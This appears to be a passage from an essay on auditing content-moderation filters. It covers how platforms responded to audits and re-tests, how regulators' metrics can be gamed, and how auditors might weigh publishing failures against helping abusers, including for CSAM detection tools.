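Given these figures, a single audit is unlikely to overload the reviewers of a very large platform. Overload is more plausible for the few engineers who understand a particular filter, and for small platforms where one person may write the rules, answer complaints and talk to the press. It is also more plausible when audits accumulate. A hundred reports a year at 33 hours each would occupy about two full-time employees, not counting the time needed for repairs.

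Critics of the platforms reply that the companies created this shortage themselves. APC lists chronic understaffing among the long-standing failures of platform safety work, and Shulruff and Menking's interviewees also described inadequate staffing. Meta has enough revenue to pay for 33 hours of staff time. But the current staff still have to do the work, and if an engineer leaves a child-safety problem to check an audit, that problem waits even if the company should have hired two engineers. Understaffing is a good reason both to publish when a team doesn't reply and to send it a report that takes less time to check.

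Audits may also help a team get more staff. TSPA argues that support from outside experts helps trust-and-safety teams make a stronger case to colleagues and executives, who increasingly want such confirmation before they commit resources. This is plausible, especially since Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said that other departments often saw them as a cost or an obstacle to new products. For example, a manager who has asked for better Amharic moderation for two years can argue more persuasively with an independently measured error rate than with another internal memo.

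TSPA's examples, however, concern experts whom companies chose to consult, such as Twitter's Trust & Safety Council, which advised on bullying and harassment until the company disbanded it. TSPA does not show that an uninvited, critical audit has ever increased a team's budget. Executives could just as easily tell the team to prepare a rebuttal. Extra resources are therefore a possible benefit, but an auditor should not count on them to make up for the time the report takes.

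### What software maintainers did with ready-made repairs

Security researchers have tried to make reports complete enough to leave the recipient little to do. For *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025), Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi searched GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code, for one widely copied coding mistake. They found 1,756 projects that an attacker could exploit, too many to handle by hand.

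Their software therefore automated most of the work. It ran each suspect program in isolation and confirmed the flaw by exploiting it, which removed false alarms. It then calculated a severity score, had the language model GPT-4 write a fix, and prepared a report for the project's maintainers. The researchers believe that anyone who discovers a flaw has an ethical obligation to help fix it.

By the time of the paper, maintainers had fixed 14% of the reported flaws, for a total of 63 repaired projects. If both figures describe the same set of reports, the researchers had contacted about 450 projects. Some maintainers were still working on a repair, and others may have abandoned their projects years earlier. Still, reporting a verified flaw with a repair attached did not lead to a quick fix in most cases. Someone still has to read the message, trust it and test the change.

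Moderation auditors are in a weaker position than people who report bugs in open-source software. They cannot prove an error by running a program, because people disagree about what counts as hate, and they cannot write a fix without seeing the classifier. But they usually write to one company with paid staff instead of hundreds of volunteers.

### What makes a report cheap to act on

Auditors save trust-and-safety teams the most work by sending the platform one file instead of hundreds of separate reports. Each row should give the message or its link, the language, the date, the settings, the platform's decision and the decision the auditor expected. The file should cover the whole test set, so that engineers can also check that a fix does not block more innocent posts. User reports would send the same material to reviewers, even though a classifier may be at fault.

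Auditors should cite the platform's own rule for the decision they expected. One trusted flagger told Sekwenz and colleagues that the organisation had reported content it was sure was illegal, but platforms replied that it did not violate their terms of service. Another, whose organisation reports intellectual property breaches, had a very high success rate and thought these cases were more clear-cut than political ones. Auditors cannot make hate speech equally clear-cut, but they can put the obvious violations first and mark the messages their own labellers disagreed on.

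Engineers will also save time if the auditor groups the errors by likely cause, such as quoted insults, reclaimed slurs or a language the system handles poorly. They can then start with the group that affects the most people. A short description of each group lets staff decide who should open the examples, so those who only need the totals don't have to read them. The auditor should report any urgent threats separately, before sending the grouped errors.

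The auditor can keep the covering note brief, but should give the publication date, name a person who will answer questions, and say whether they want corrections, a repair or both. Offering to run a fresh set of messages after any change also helps, since the team can then show its managers an independent result. With such a file, an engineer might be able to rerun the test in an afternoon. If disputed labels explain most of the errors, the team can tell the auditor before publication and before anyone spends weeks retraining the filter.

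## What companies did after they were told

Auditors have rarely retested a product to see whether the company fixed the fault they reported. The most careful follow-up comes from outside content moderation, in a study that retested products from the companies covered by *Gender Shades*, the 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis software. *Gender Shades* had adapted the disclosure routine of computer security to algorithmic bias.

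### Gender Shades and its re-test

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. They used photographs of members of parliament, grouped by gender and by lighter or darker skin. On 19 December 2017, they sent the three companies their paper with the company names removed. They released the results with the names 52 days later, on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results alongside her own. This procedure became known as coordinated bias disclosure.

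*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) describes the second test, which took place in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.37% for Amazon and 22.50% for Kairos.

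The table gives the gap between each product's error rates for the group it served worst and the group it served best.

| Company | New version released | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 days after notice | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 189 days after notice | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 190 days after notice | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | Received no notice | Not tested | 31.4 points |
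| Kairos | Received no notice | Not tested | 22.5 points |

IBM built a copy of the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini's second test measured 16.97%, and without it the public would have had only IBM's figure.

### Notice, publicity and competition

The companies improved after the audit, but the re-test can't show which part of the procedure caused the improvement. All three received private notice, then bad publicity, and each knew that its rivals were in the same position. They may have been planning better versions anyway.

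None of the three companies released a new version during the 52 days of private notice, so notice alone did not produce a finished repair. But IBM already had updated results when the names became public, so it had probably started work because of the notice. Microsoft and Face++ released their new versions within a day of each other in June, which could reflect competition or coincidence.

Amazon and Kairos are a weak comparison group because nobody had tested them in 2017. They may have improved as much as the others from a worse start, or not at all. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they cannot judge the two companies' rate of improvement, yet conclude that the audit was much more effective for the companies it targeted. They also chose Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, and Amazon because police forces were using its product.

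Testing all three original products the day before publication would have separated the effects of notice and publicity. This would have taken little work, since the researchers already had the photographs. Auditors of moderation systems could also run a test the day before they publish.

Even a clear result would not fully apply to moderation. The companies could reduce errors for darker-skinned women without making more errors elsewhere, and their overall error rates fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. But a platform that lowers a filter's threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

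### Re-tests of moderation systems

Few re-tests of moderation systems exist, and none has the scale and design of the *Gender Shades* follow-up. Most are small checks by campaign groups on whether a platform still approves prohibited advertisements.

Global Witness's test in Ethiopia is the clearest case of a re-test after notice. Facebook approved two more hateful advertisements after Meta had admitted that approving the first twelve was a mistake. Global Witness's *‘Now is the time to kill’* states that all twelve came from Facebook posts that people had already reported, seven of which Facebook had removed. Meta therefore already had examples of this hate speech, but its advertising review did not stop them. Still, the second test came only a week later, probably too soon for Meta to have retrained a classifier, so it shows only that Meta had made no effective quick fix.

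Something similar happened after the Kenyan test. Meta published an account of its election preparations on 20 July 2022, and Global Witness then resubmitted one English and one Swahili advertisement. Facebook approved both, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022). Meta's Nick Clegg later wrote that the report had helped the company improve its AI systems to find "the same or similar content", according to Foxglove's *We helped reduce hate speech on Facebook in the Kenyan election* (2022). Foxglove, a legal campaign group that had worked on the test, complained that Meta would not reveal how much hate speech had got through. Nobody outside Meta could check whether its systems had improved.

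Facebook partly fixed its advertising system after a test of advertisements aimed at teenagers. In May 2021, the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, found that Facebook approved advertisements promoting pill abuse, anorexia and gambling to users aged 13 to 17. Facebook then stopped advertisers from targeting under-18s by their interests. In September, the group submitted the same six advertisements and Facebook approved them all, most within an hour, according to the group's *Broken Promises*. The change prevented advertisers from singling out teenagers interested in extreme weight loss, but it did not fix the review that should have rejected the advertisements. The testers cancelled the advertisements before they ran.

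Later cases suggest that Meta removes reported items more reliably than it prevents similar ones. In September 2026, the same watchdog reported more than 300 advertisements containing suspected AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Meta had already removed about half and took down the rest after being alerted, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026).

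The news site Indicator has spent longer tracking advertisements for "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. Meta announced in June 2025 that it was building technology to detect these advertisements. In September 2026, Indicator counted at least 11,336 of them since February. At least 5,909 (52%) promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the total, but the advertisements had reached millions of users. The company replied that criminals were adapting their tactics. That could explain why new websites got through, but it is a poor explanation for websites that Meta already knew about.

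The best-documented repair of a moderation tool is Jigsaw's work on Perspective. Users had found that the first version gave overly high toxicity scores to comments containing words such as "gay" or "lesbian". *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) compares the first and fifth versions on a set of artificial sentences and finds that the fifth treated identity groups more equally. Jigsaw also published the failure and ran a public competition on it, which *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) calls rare among commercial providers.

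However, *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports a check with scores very similar to those from August 2017. Both results can be correct because the two tests used different text. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues found that the word "gay" still raised Perspective's score, so Jigsaw had reduced the bias but not removed it.

Researchers have also repeated tests of other parts of platforms. In April 2025, Global Witness told TikTok that its search suggestions were leading children's accounts to pornography. TikTok said it had acted immediately, but Global Witness found the problem again in July and August, according to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*. JURIST's *TikTok ‘rabbit holes’ still drive youth towards suicidal content* (2025) covers an Amnesty International test that confirmed the organization's 2023 findings. *When transparency falls short* found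 that X still reported moderating everything by hand with no delay, although earlier studies had shown its reports were unreliable.

These examples probably make platforms look worse than they are. A campaign group is more likely to repeat a test when it suspects the problem remains, and a second failure makes a better news story than a quiet repair. Companies could correct this impression with their own figures, but outsiders rarely check them. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) notes that platforms usually report precision, which they estimate by having experts review a sample of enforcement decisions. Precision does not show whether a platform has started catching abuse it used to miss.

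### How software companies responded to notice

Recent security cases show a wider range of responses, partly because security researchers more often record what happened after they gave notice.

*Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) examines a weakness in Android, Google's phone operating system. A developer can require other apps to have a permission before they can read its app's data. Unless the developer chooses a stricter setting, Android grants this permission to any app that asks, without telling the user. The researchers found 307 pairs of apps from different developers in which one app could obtain the other's data, including contacts, messages and medical records.

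The researchers reported the apps to Google and wrote to developers whose apps exposed identifiable kinds of data. Forty-three developers acknowledged the report, and 14 confirmed that a new version fixed the problem. The paper does not give the number of developers contacted, so the repair rate of 14 out of 43 covers only those who replied. Google had sent no substantive response. An earlier research team had told Google about the same weakness, which the company acknowledged but described as a consequence of Android's openness.

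Each developer could protect one app, but only Google could change the default that had exposed all the apps. Moderation services and the websites that use them also control different parts of the system, so an auditor who tells only one of them about a problem may get a fix that leaves most users unprotected.

Nansen, the owner of the online file store Chain-FS, reacted with hostility. Nansen had promised that even Chain-FS's own administrators could not read customers' files, and had marketed the service in Australia to survivors of domestic violence. Teague and Mirzaei (2025), in *Security Analysis of Chain-FS service*, found that the server could discover short passwords by guessing, and that sharing a file sent its password to the server. They told Nansen on 13 December 2024, offered to help fix the flaws and said they expected to publish after 90 days.

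Nansen refused to discuss a repair, insisted that the researchers not publish at all, and complained to the university. It also said that they had examined only a pilot version, although its website did not mention this. When the researchers checked again on 30 March 2025, Nansen had raised the minimum password length from six characters to eight. They judged that this made no substantial difference, and both main faults remained. They published two days later.

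A company's tone is a poor guide to what it will fix. Meta politely agreed with Global Witness and then approved the next two advertisements. Nansen fought publication but still made a small change. Nansen's response also shows why auditors should set a publication date when they give notice. If Teague and Mirzaei had agreed to wait for a complete fix, they might never have been able to warn the people relying on the service.

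### Fixing the examples and leaving the fault

A company that knows exactly how an auditor measures a problem can improve its score more easily than it can fix the problem, and it may do so without meaning to deceive anyone. For example, an engineer who receives a list of 780 missed messages may reasonably start by making sure the filter catches those messages.

Internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters describe a deliberate version of this, according to a Reuters report republished by Carrier Management (2025). Japanese regulators had been judging Meta's efforts against scam advertisements by searching its public advertisement library. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were using to find scams, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. By the end, they were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none on the last four days.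 Meta later compiled keyword lists to imitate the searches that regulators in other countries were likely to run.

Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the company had removed these advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams on the platform. Removing them from the platforms is a fair defence, because each deletion protected someone. But the searches no longer gave a representative sample of the scams that remained. If a platform carries 10,000 scam advertisements and staff delete the 500 that a regulator's searches find, the regulator's count falls by 100% and the number of scams falls by 5%. The documents also described the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists", which is hard to reconcile with a simple clean-up.

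Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, analyse a related problem mathematically. They imagine a regulator that uses software to score each recommended item from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. The regulator averages the scores, weighting each by how often users see the item, and approves the platform if the average is below a limit. The software may give different scores to different versions of the same harmful item, such as copies with different captions.

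In one example, two versions of an item are equally harmful, but one scores 0.95 and the other 0.15. With a limit of 0.20, a platform that showed only the first version would fail. It could pass by showing only the second, even though what its users saw would be just as harmful.

Burnat and Davidson propose grouping equivalent versions and giving each the highest score in its group. Both versions then score 0.95, so a platform gains nothing by switching between them. The remedy also limits how much harm a platform can hide. The share of harmful content cannot exceed the average score divided by the lowest score of any harmful group, plus an allowance for labelling mistakes. If that lowest score is 0.95 and there are no mistakes, a platform that keeps its average score within the limit of 0.20 can show at most 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 21%, harmful content.

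The researchers simulated 500 random catalogues of content, with a platform that chose whatever was most profitable within the limit. When the regulator scored each version separately, all the content shown was harmful. With the remedy, an average of 11.6% was harmful. The researchers made up the scores and profits and tested no real platform, so these figures show that a platform could seriously game such a measure, but they don't show that any platform does.

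The remedy also fails when the software misses every version of something. If the highest score in a harmful group is 0.05, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 400%, which rules nothing out. Human labels are another problem. Burnat and Davidson warn that good average agreement between labellers is not enough, because a platform could focus on the few items with wrong labels.

An auditor of a filter could borrow the idea by counting a threat as caught only if the filter catches every wording of it in the test. Suppose the test contains 100 threats in five wordings each, and the filter catches four wordings of every threat. Its recall is 80% by message but zero by threat. Publishing both figures would show that the filter catches most messages but doesn't reliably catch any of the threats.

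### Checking a repair

To detect a fix that covers only the tested messages, auditors can divide their messages at random before the audit begins, send only one half and keep the other for later. Because the division is random, the first half's results are a fair estimate of how the filter would have handled the second half during the original test. Leaving some of the sent messages out of the report is not enough, because the company may have recorded every message it received.

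This invented example starts from AutoMod's overall rates in the Twitch audit. An auditor has 1,000 hateful messages, sends 500 of them and gives the company the results. After the company announces a fix, the auditor sends all 1,000, along with some new harmless messages.

| | Before the report | If the company blocks only the reported misses | If it lowers the threshold | If it improves the classifier |
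|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on the 500 reported messages | 22% | 100% | 45% | 64% |
| Recall on the 500 unseen messages | Not tested | 22% | 45% | 60% |
| True negative rate | 84% | 84% | 62% | 86% |

If the auditor repeated only the original messages, the worst repair would look like the best. The auditor also needs to test harmless messages, because without them a lower threshold would look like a better classifier.

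The groups have to be fairly large. Chance alone could produce a difference of about five percentage points with 500 messages in each group, and about 16 points with 50, which is enough to hide many real improvements.

Repeating old examples is still useful when a company fails on them. Facebook again approved the same six advertisements aimed at teenagers, which showed that it had not made even a narrow fix to its advertising review. If it had rejected all six, the group would have needed new advertisements to find out whether the review had improved. The *Gender Shades* researchers were partly protected from this problem because they had not given the photographs to any company before the second test. But their paper explained how to assemble the collection, and IBM had done so.

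Unseen messages from the same collection can share the same quirks, so an auditor should also write new variants of each type of error. If the filter wrongly blocked people who quoted an insult to complain about it, the new set should include other insults, other complaints and other languages. Tests in other countries matter too. According to Meta's documents, when governments required Meta to verify advertisers' identities, scam advertisements in those countries fell by as much as 29%, but its system showed many of the blocked advertisements to users elsewhere. An auditor who re-tested only in the regulated country would have seen the fall and missed the advertisements that moved.

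A system may also change between two tests for reasons unrelated to the audit. When researchers rescored a large collection of text with a later version of Perspective in 2023, the number of passages it labelled toxic fell by 49%. An auditor who had complained about false alarms could easily have mistaken this general shift for a response to the complaint. *Bye Bye Perspective API* recommends tying every result to a model version. If the provider does not disclose the version, the auditor can record the date and also test for a type of error that was not reported to the company. Equal improvement in both types would suggest a general update.

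The best time for a second test depends on the fix. A platform can change a threshold in a day, while Microsoft and Face++ took about six months to release new models. An auditor could test just before publication to measure what the company did in response to private notice, and again six months later to allow time for retraining. The auditor can tell the company that a later test is coming without revealing the date or the accounts and messages it will use.

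## Whether publishing failures helps abusers

An auditor who has notified a platform and re-tested its filter still has to decide how much to publish, because the findings could help abusers. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) reviewed research on the security of language software and found that most papers treated misuse as an afterthought, if they considered it at all. For example, *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025), which tested how an OpenAI model judges hateful memes, acknowledges in its ethics statement that people could exploit the findings, but asserts that the value of reporting flaws "outweighs the misuse risk". It gives no estimate of the value or the risk.

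The assertion may be right, but it depends on facts about abusers, users and platforms that somebody could check.

### The arguments and their premises

| Argument | What would have to be true | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| For: abusers already know | People were using the gap before publication | Posts from before the audit |
| For: determined abusers would find out | Trying messages on the filter is cheap | The time and accounts an outsider needs to find the gap |
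| For: users need a warning | Users can do something about the gap | Whether people who act on the warning receive less abuse |
| For: secrecy protects negligent platforms | Platforms repair published faults sooner | Repair dates with and without publication |
| Against: publication reaches less skilled abusers | Some people could use the gap but would not have found it | New accounts using the gap after publication |
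| Against: publication gathers scattered knowledge | Several groups each knew a part, and none knew the whole | Whether abusers begin to use parts they had not used before |
| Against: the weakness may last | The platform cannot close the gap soon without blocking many innocent posts | Re-tests that measure both kinds of error |

Nobody appears to have counted how often people exploit a gap in a moderation system before and after an audit describes it, which would be the most direct test. A platform could do this from its own records, but outsiders would struggle because they see only the messages that got through. The Chinese network of paid promoters changed its article formats after a television exposé, so some operators do respond to publicity, but this doesn't show that publicity attracts new ones. Most of the useful measurements come from software security.

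### What happened when researchers published software flaws

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared attacks on software flaws after full disclosure and after limited disclosure. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. This counts against the claim that attackers already know what is being disclosed. But the total number of attacks was no higher, so full disclosure mostly made attacks happen earlier.

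The effect was larger when people were reporting many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may choose busy periods, when security staff have too much to deal with. If abusers behave the same way, an audit published during a harassment campaign could do more harm than the same audit published a month later.

Attackers also exploited flaws that had been kept secret. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly. They also found that a patch for a previously unknown flaw set off a spike in attacks, probably because the patch revealed the flaw before many users had installed it. A platform that runs its own filter should largely avoid that spike, since its users have nothing to install.

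The evidence that publication speeds up repair is stronger. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), estimated that instant disclosure led vendors to release patches almost 29 days sooner. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws.

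*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* reaches a compatible result in theory. In its model, a public body decides how long a vendor may keep a flaw private, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. The vendor typically takes longer than is best for society, so the public body can improve the outcome by shortening that period. Giving the vendor more time does not always produce a better patch.

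These results support advance notice with a deadline, but the timings probably don't apply to moderation. The data are old, and attackers can now use AI to turn a patch into a working attack within half an hour. A software vendor also usually knows when it has fixed a flaw, while a platform may spend months retraining a classifier and still miss many of the same messages.

### Who would learn something new

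Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to judge whether a publication will help attackers or defenders more. They begin with what each side would have known anyway. Reading about a weakness does little for expert attackers who would have found it themselves, or for people who lack the skill to use it. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it.

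For a chat filter, how much publishing failures helps abusers depends on what the auditor publishes. Anyone who can post a message can see whether it appears, so finding a single gap takes little skill. Finding out which of twenty gaps is the widest may take thousands of messages. A ranked list is therefore more useful to an abuser than any one item on it, even if every item was already known to someone.

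*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people manipulate AI search engines, gives better evidence than most that abusers already know the methods. It found that companies were already selling related services, and concluded that its measurements would help defenders more than manipulators. These services show that the sellers had the knowledge and that customers could buy it, but not that everyone who might want it had it. Free instructions would reach people unwilling to pay. The researchers sensibly withheld their templates for producing manipulative content.

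Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common defence that a finding adds little to the existing literature, or that another team would soon have published it. If everyone reasoned this way, no single paper would count as harmful, so Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to take. The Twitch team's point that the alterations it tested were already well documented is partly a defence of this kind. Shevlane and Dafoe would give weight to the team's other point, that determined abusers probably know these alterations already.

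To benefit from publication, defenders also have to learn something from it. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a company such as Facebook employs many AI researchers and is well placed to discover a problem itself. Even if it has, an audit can put pressure on executives who had decided not to pay for a repair. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude the wider benefits of openness from their calculation, so a finding can fail their test and still be worth publishing.

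Their framework also considers how easily a weakness can be fixed. Vendors can often patch software within weeks and send the patch to everyone, so disclosing software flaws often favours defenders. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. He acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice.

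Moderation failures differ in how quickly platforms can fix them. A platform that forgot to switch on its filter in one language can correct the mistake in a day. But if a platform's classifier cannot recognise insinuation, publishing the failure may draw attention to a weakness that lasts for years.

### What users gain from knowing

Openness helps most clearly when a platform has wrongly acted against someone. The Blog of the APA's *the democratic perils of hidden moderation* (2025) points out that users cannot identify or try to correct mistakes if they don't know the platform has penalised them. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) cites earlier research in which explaining removals made users less likely to break the rules again. Both sources concern openness about rules and decisions, and neither shows what happens when people learn which rule-breaking messages a filter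 misses.

A warning about under-moderation is useful if the reader can act on it. A streamer who learns that the automatic filter misses most implicit hate can recruit human moderators, but a teenager who learns the same thing about a large social network may be able to do little except leave. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly object that the phrase "let the users decide for themselves" stops sounding empowering when users have no good options.

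Precautions can also move abuse to other people. In an extension of the model in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, some users can protect themselves before a patch arrives. This gives the public body more leverage over the vendor but can raise the total cost to society, because those users impose harm on those who cannot protect themselves. Similarly, if well-informed streamers add moderators and abusers turn to smaller channels, the warning protects the streamers who read it more than it reduces abuse overall.

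A participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said platform companies avoid openness because "they are afraid of the bad actors who game their systems". The fear is reasonable, but a negligent company could give the same explanation, and outsiders could not tell the difference. The study also found that secrecy limits the feedback experts and the public can give, so some faults may last longer.

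### A rate is not a recipe

An economic model of moderation helps separate what an auditor can safely publish from what is better withheld. *Content Moderation with Opaque Policies* (Kominers and Shapiro, 2024) models a sender who posts a message, a moderator who can block all or part of it, and a receiver who decides what to do. The message contains a claim about the world, for example that an official is corrupt. It also contains a "key", a detail that someone needs in order to act, such as the official's home address.

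If the receiver neither knows nor trusts the moderator's policy, blocking the address still works. The receiver may take the blocking as proof of corruption, but still does not know where to go. Blocking the claim, however, can backfire, because a suspicious receiver may believe it more strongly. Blocking false claims can reliably help only when receivers know the policy and trust the moderator to apply it.

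Kominers and Shapiro built the model to study platforms, but the same distinction applies to audits. The finding that a filter misses 78% of hateful messages describes how well the filter works, while a list of the messages that get through shows abusers how to evade it. If an auditor withholds the list, a would-be abuser has to find the gap independently. Withholding the rate protects hardly anyone, since an abuser can't learn what to write from a percentage, and doing so may lead users to suspect that the auditor is shielding the platform.

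In a later version, *Robust Content Moderation* (2026), Kominers and Shapiro show that blocking reliably prevents an outcome only if it removes the information from every source the receiver could use. They give the example of a user who can get bomb-making instructions from another platform. Likewise, an auditor gains nothing by withholding a list that already circulates in a public forum.

The paper also considers instructions that would help someone make either a bomb or a useful fertiliser. A moderator cannot prevent one use without preventing the other. Auditors face this problem too, because other researchers need the list of failures to check the audit, and abusers want the same list. The paper's model does not measure how abusers behave, so it cannot show how large either effect is.

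### Counting the extra abuse and the earlier repair

A simple calculation brings these considerations together. Publication reduces abuse overall if

existing abuse per day × days by which publication brings repair forward

is greater than

extra abuse per day caused by publication × days from publication to repair.

Suppose a filter has a gap that lets through 100 abusive messages a day. If the auditor says nothing, the platform closes the gap after 300 days. If the auditor publishes at once, the platform closes it after 60 days, but until then people send 20 extra abusive messages a day through it. If the auditor notifies the platform and promises to publish on day 90, the platform closes the gap on day 75. The second half of the table uses the same numbers for a gap that the platform never closes, and counts only the first year.

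| | Publish at once | Give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Repairable fault** | | |
| Repair comes forward by | 240 days | 225 days |
| Existing abuse prevented | 24,000 | 22,500 |
| Days public but unrepaired | 60 | 0 |
| Extra abuse caused | 1,200 | 0 |
| Net change in abusive messages | −22,800 | −22,500 |
| **Fault that is never repaired** | | |
| Existing abuse prevented | 0 | 0 |
| Days public but unrepaired | 365 | 275 |
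| Extra abuse caused | 7,300 | 5,500 |
| Net change in abusive messages | +7,300 | +5,500 |

For the repairable fault, publishing at once and giving notice first are both far better than silence. Publishing at once is slightly better because it adds 1,200 messages, while the slower repair after notice lets through 1,500 more. If publication prompted 100 extra messages a day instead of 20, it would add 6,000, and giving notice would prevent 4,500 more messages than publishing at once. The two choices are equal at 25 extra messages a day.

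The result depends heavily on how much publication speeds up the repair. If the repair came only 29 days sooner, the estimate for software, publication would prevent 2,900 messages, but the gap would stay public and open for 271 days. Publishing at once would then increase abuse if it prompted more than about 11 extra messages a day. At 20 a day, it would prompt 5,420.

If nobody can repair a fault, telling the platform before publication only delays the harm. Notice is useful mainly because the auditor learns what kind of fault it is before deciding what to publish. If the platform explains convincingly that no repair is in sight, the auditor can leave out the details that make the gap easy to exploit. If this cut the extra abuse from 20 messages a day to 2, publication on day 90 would add 550 messages in the first year instead of 5,500.

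Publishing a failure that the platform does not fix can still reduce abuse if users can protect themselves. If a warning helped them avoid 30 of the original 100 messages a day, that would outweigh the 20 extra ones. The auditor would have to check that the abuse had not moved to other users.

The argument about negligent platforms is most convincing when a platform could repair a fault but refuses to. If the invented platform would have left the gap open forever, but closes it 60 days after bad publicity, immediate publication prevents 30,500 messages in the first year and adds 1,200. An auditor cannot always tell whether a platform is unwilling or unable to make a repair, but a platform that never replies to a notice has given no reason to think the repair is impossible.

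The calculation treats every message as equally harmful, so an auditor would need to give a death threat more weight than an insult. It may also overstate the harm of publication. If abusers respond as the attackers in Mitra and Ransbotham's study did, they would have sent some of the extra messages later anyway.

### Child sexual abuse material

Deciding whether to publish failures is hardest for tools that detect child sexual abuse material, because even one missed item can cause extreme harm and many organisations may rely on the same tool. For years, the tools that match uploads against known abuse images relied partly on keeping their methods secret. Researchers later showed that such tools were weak. Secrecy may have slowed some offenders, but it also delayed the outside testing that could have led to better tools.

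Researchers have few safe ways to do that testing. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that results from substitute material may not carry over to real material, so researchers could overstate a tool's performance or miss an important failure. It also warns that publishing a detector, or the signal it relies on, may help offenders evade detection.

The figures needed for the calculation are also poor. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (Grimm, 2024) examined what technology companies and the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation disclose. About half of the organisations published meaningful and reasonably accurate data, while the rest published nothing or had severe problems with data quality. Grimm also found that reports grew over the past decade largely because the number of social media accounts grew. A rise in reports after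 an audit would therefore not prove that the audit had helped offenders.

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) wrote a disclosure policy for the detector they describe in *Evaluation without Generation*. They worked with the child-protection organisation Thorn on the detector, which is meant for websites where people share AI image models. Users of these sites upload small add-on files that specialise a model in a particular subject, which in some cases is abuse images. The detector classifies files by their effect on the model's internal activity, so nobody has to generate an image. In the main test it identified all 126 abuse-related files, though the researchers caution that this is not evidence of near-perfect detection in real use. They did not say where the files were, what they were called or how they had gained access to them.

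Suriyakumar and colleagues ask anyone who finds a weakness in the tool to report it to them privately and include a demonstration and any plans to publish. They promise to respond promptly and help with a fix. Once the fix has been "deployed to all current users", they encourage the finder to publish.

This policy works well for a fault that the team can repair. Like the notice period in the invented example, it means the weakness is fixed before it becomes public. The team also has good reason to fix it, since it wants other organisations to adopt the tool and considers outside research on its weaknesses essential.

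But the policy sets no limit on how long a finder may have to wait. If ten organisations used the tool and nine installed the repair within 60 days but the tenth never did, the finder would have to wait forever. The same would happen if the team lost its funding or could not devise a repair. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* observes that coordinated disclosure presupposes that those affected have both the incentive and the ability to fix the problem. The team asks finders for their timelines, so a finder could propose a date, but the policy does not explain what happens when that date passes.

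Publishing everything after 90 days would be a bad remedy, because if no repair exists, it would give offenders a method without protecting children. Instead, after 90 days without a repair, the finder could confidentially warn every organisation using the tool, so that each could add human review or a second detector. After 180 days, the finder could announce publicly that a serious weakness exists and which versions it affects, without explaining the weakness. The finder could share the technical details only with vetted researchers until a repair is in place.

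The tenth organisation would then lose its veto over any public warning, and the team would still face some pressure. Offenders would learn from the announcement that there was something to find, and somebody in the wider circle might leak the details. These risks are easier to accept than permanent silence, which would leave the organisations relying on the tool unaware that they need another safeguard.

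### Releasing part of the evidence

Most moderation audits involve less danger than this, but their authors can also publish some of the evidence and restrict the rest.

| What the auditor releases | What other researchers lose | What would-be abusers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rates only | The chance to check labels and find mistakes in the test set | Knowledge that the filter is weak, but not where |
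| Rates and broad categories of error | The chance to repeat the same test, though they can build a similar one | An idea of where to look |
| Full data for approved researchers | Access, if they do not get approval | Little, unless someone leaks the data |
| Examples after a delay | Time, and perhaps the version of the filter that the auditor tested | Examples that work only if the gap is still open |
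| Everything at once | Nothing | Ready-made examples while the gap is open |

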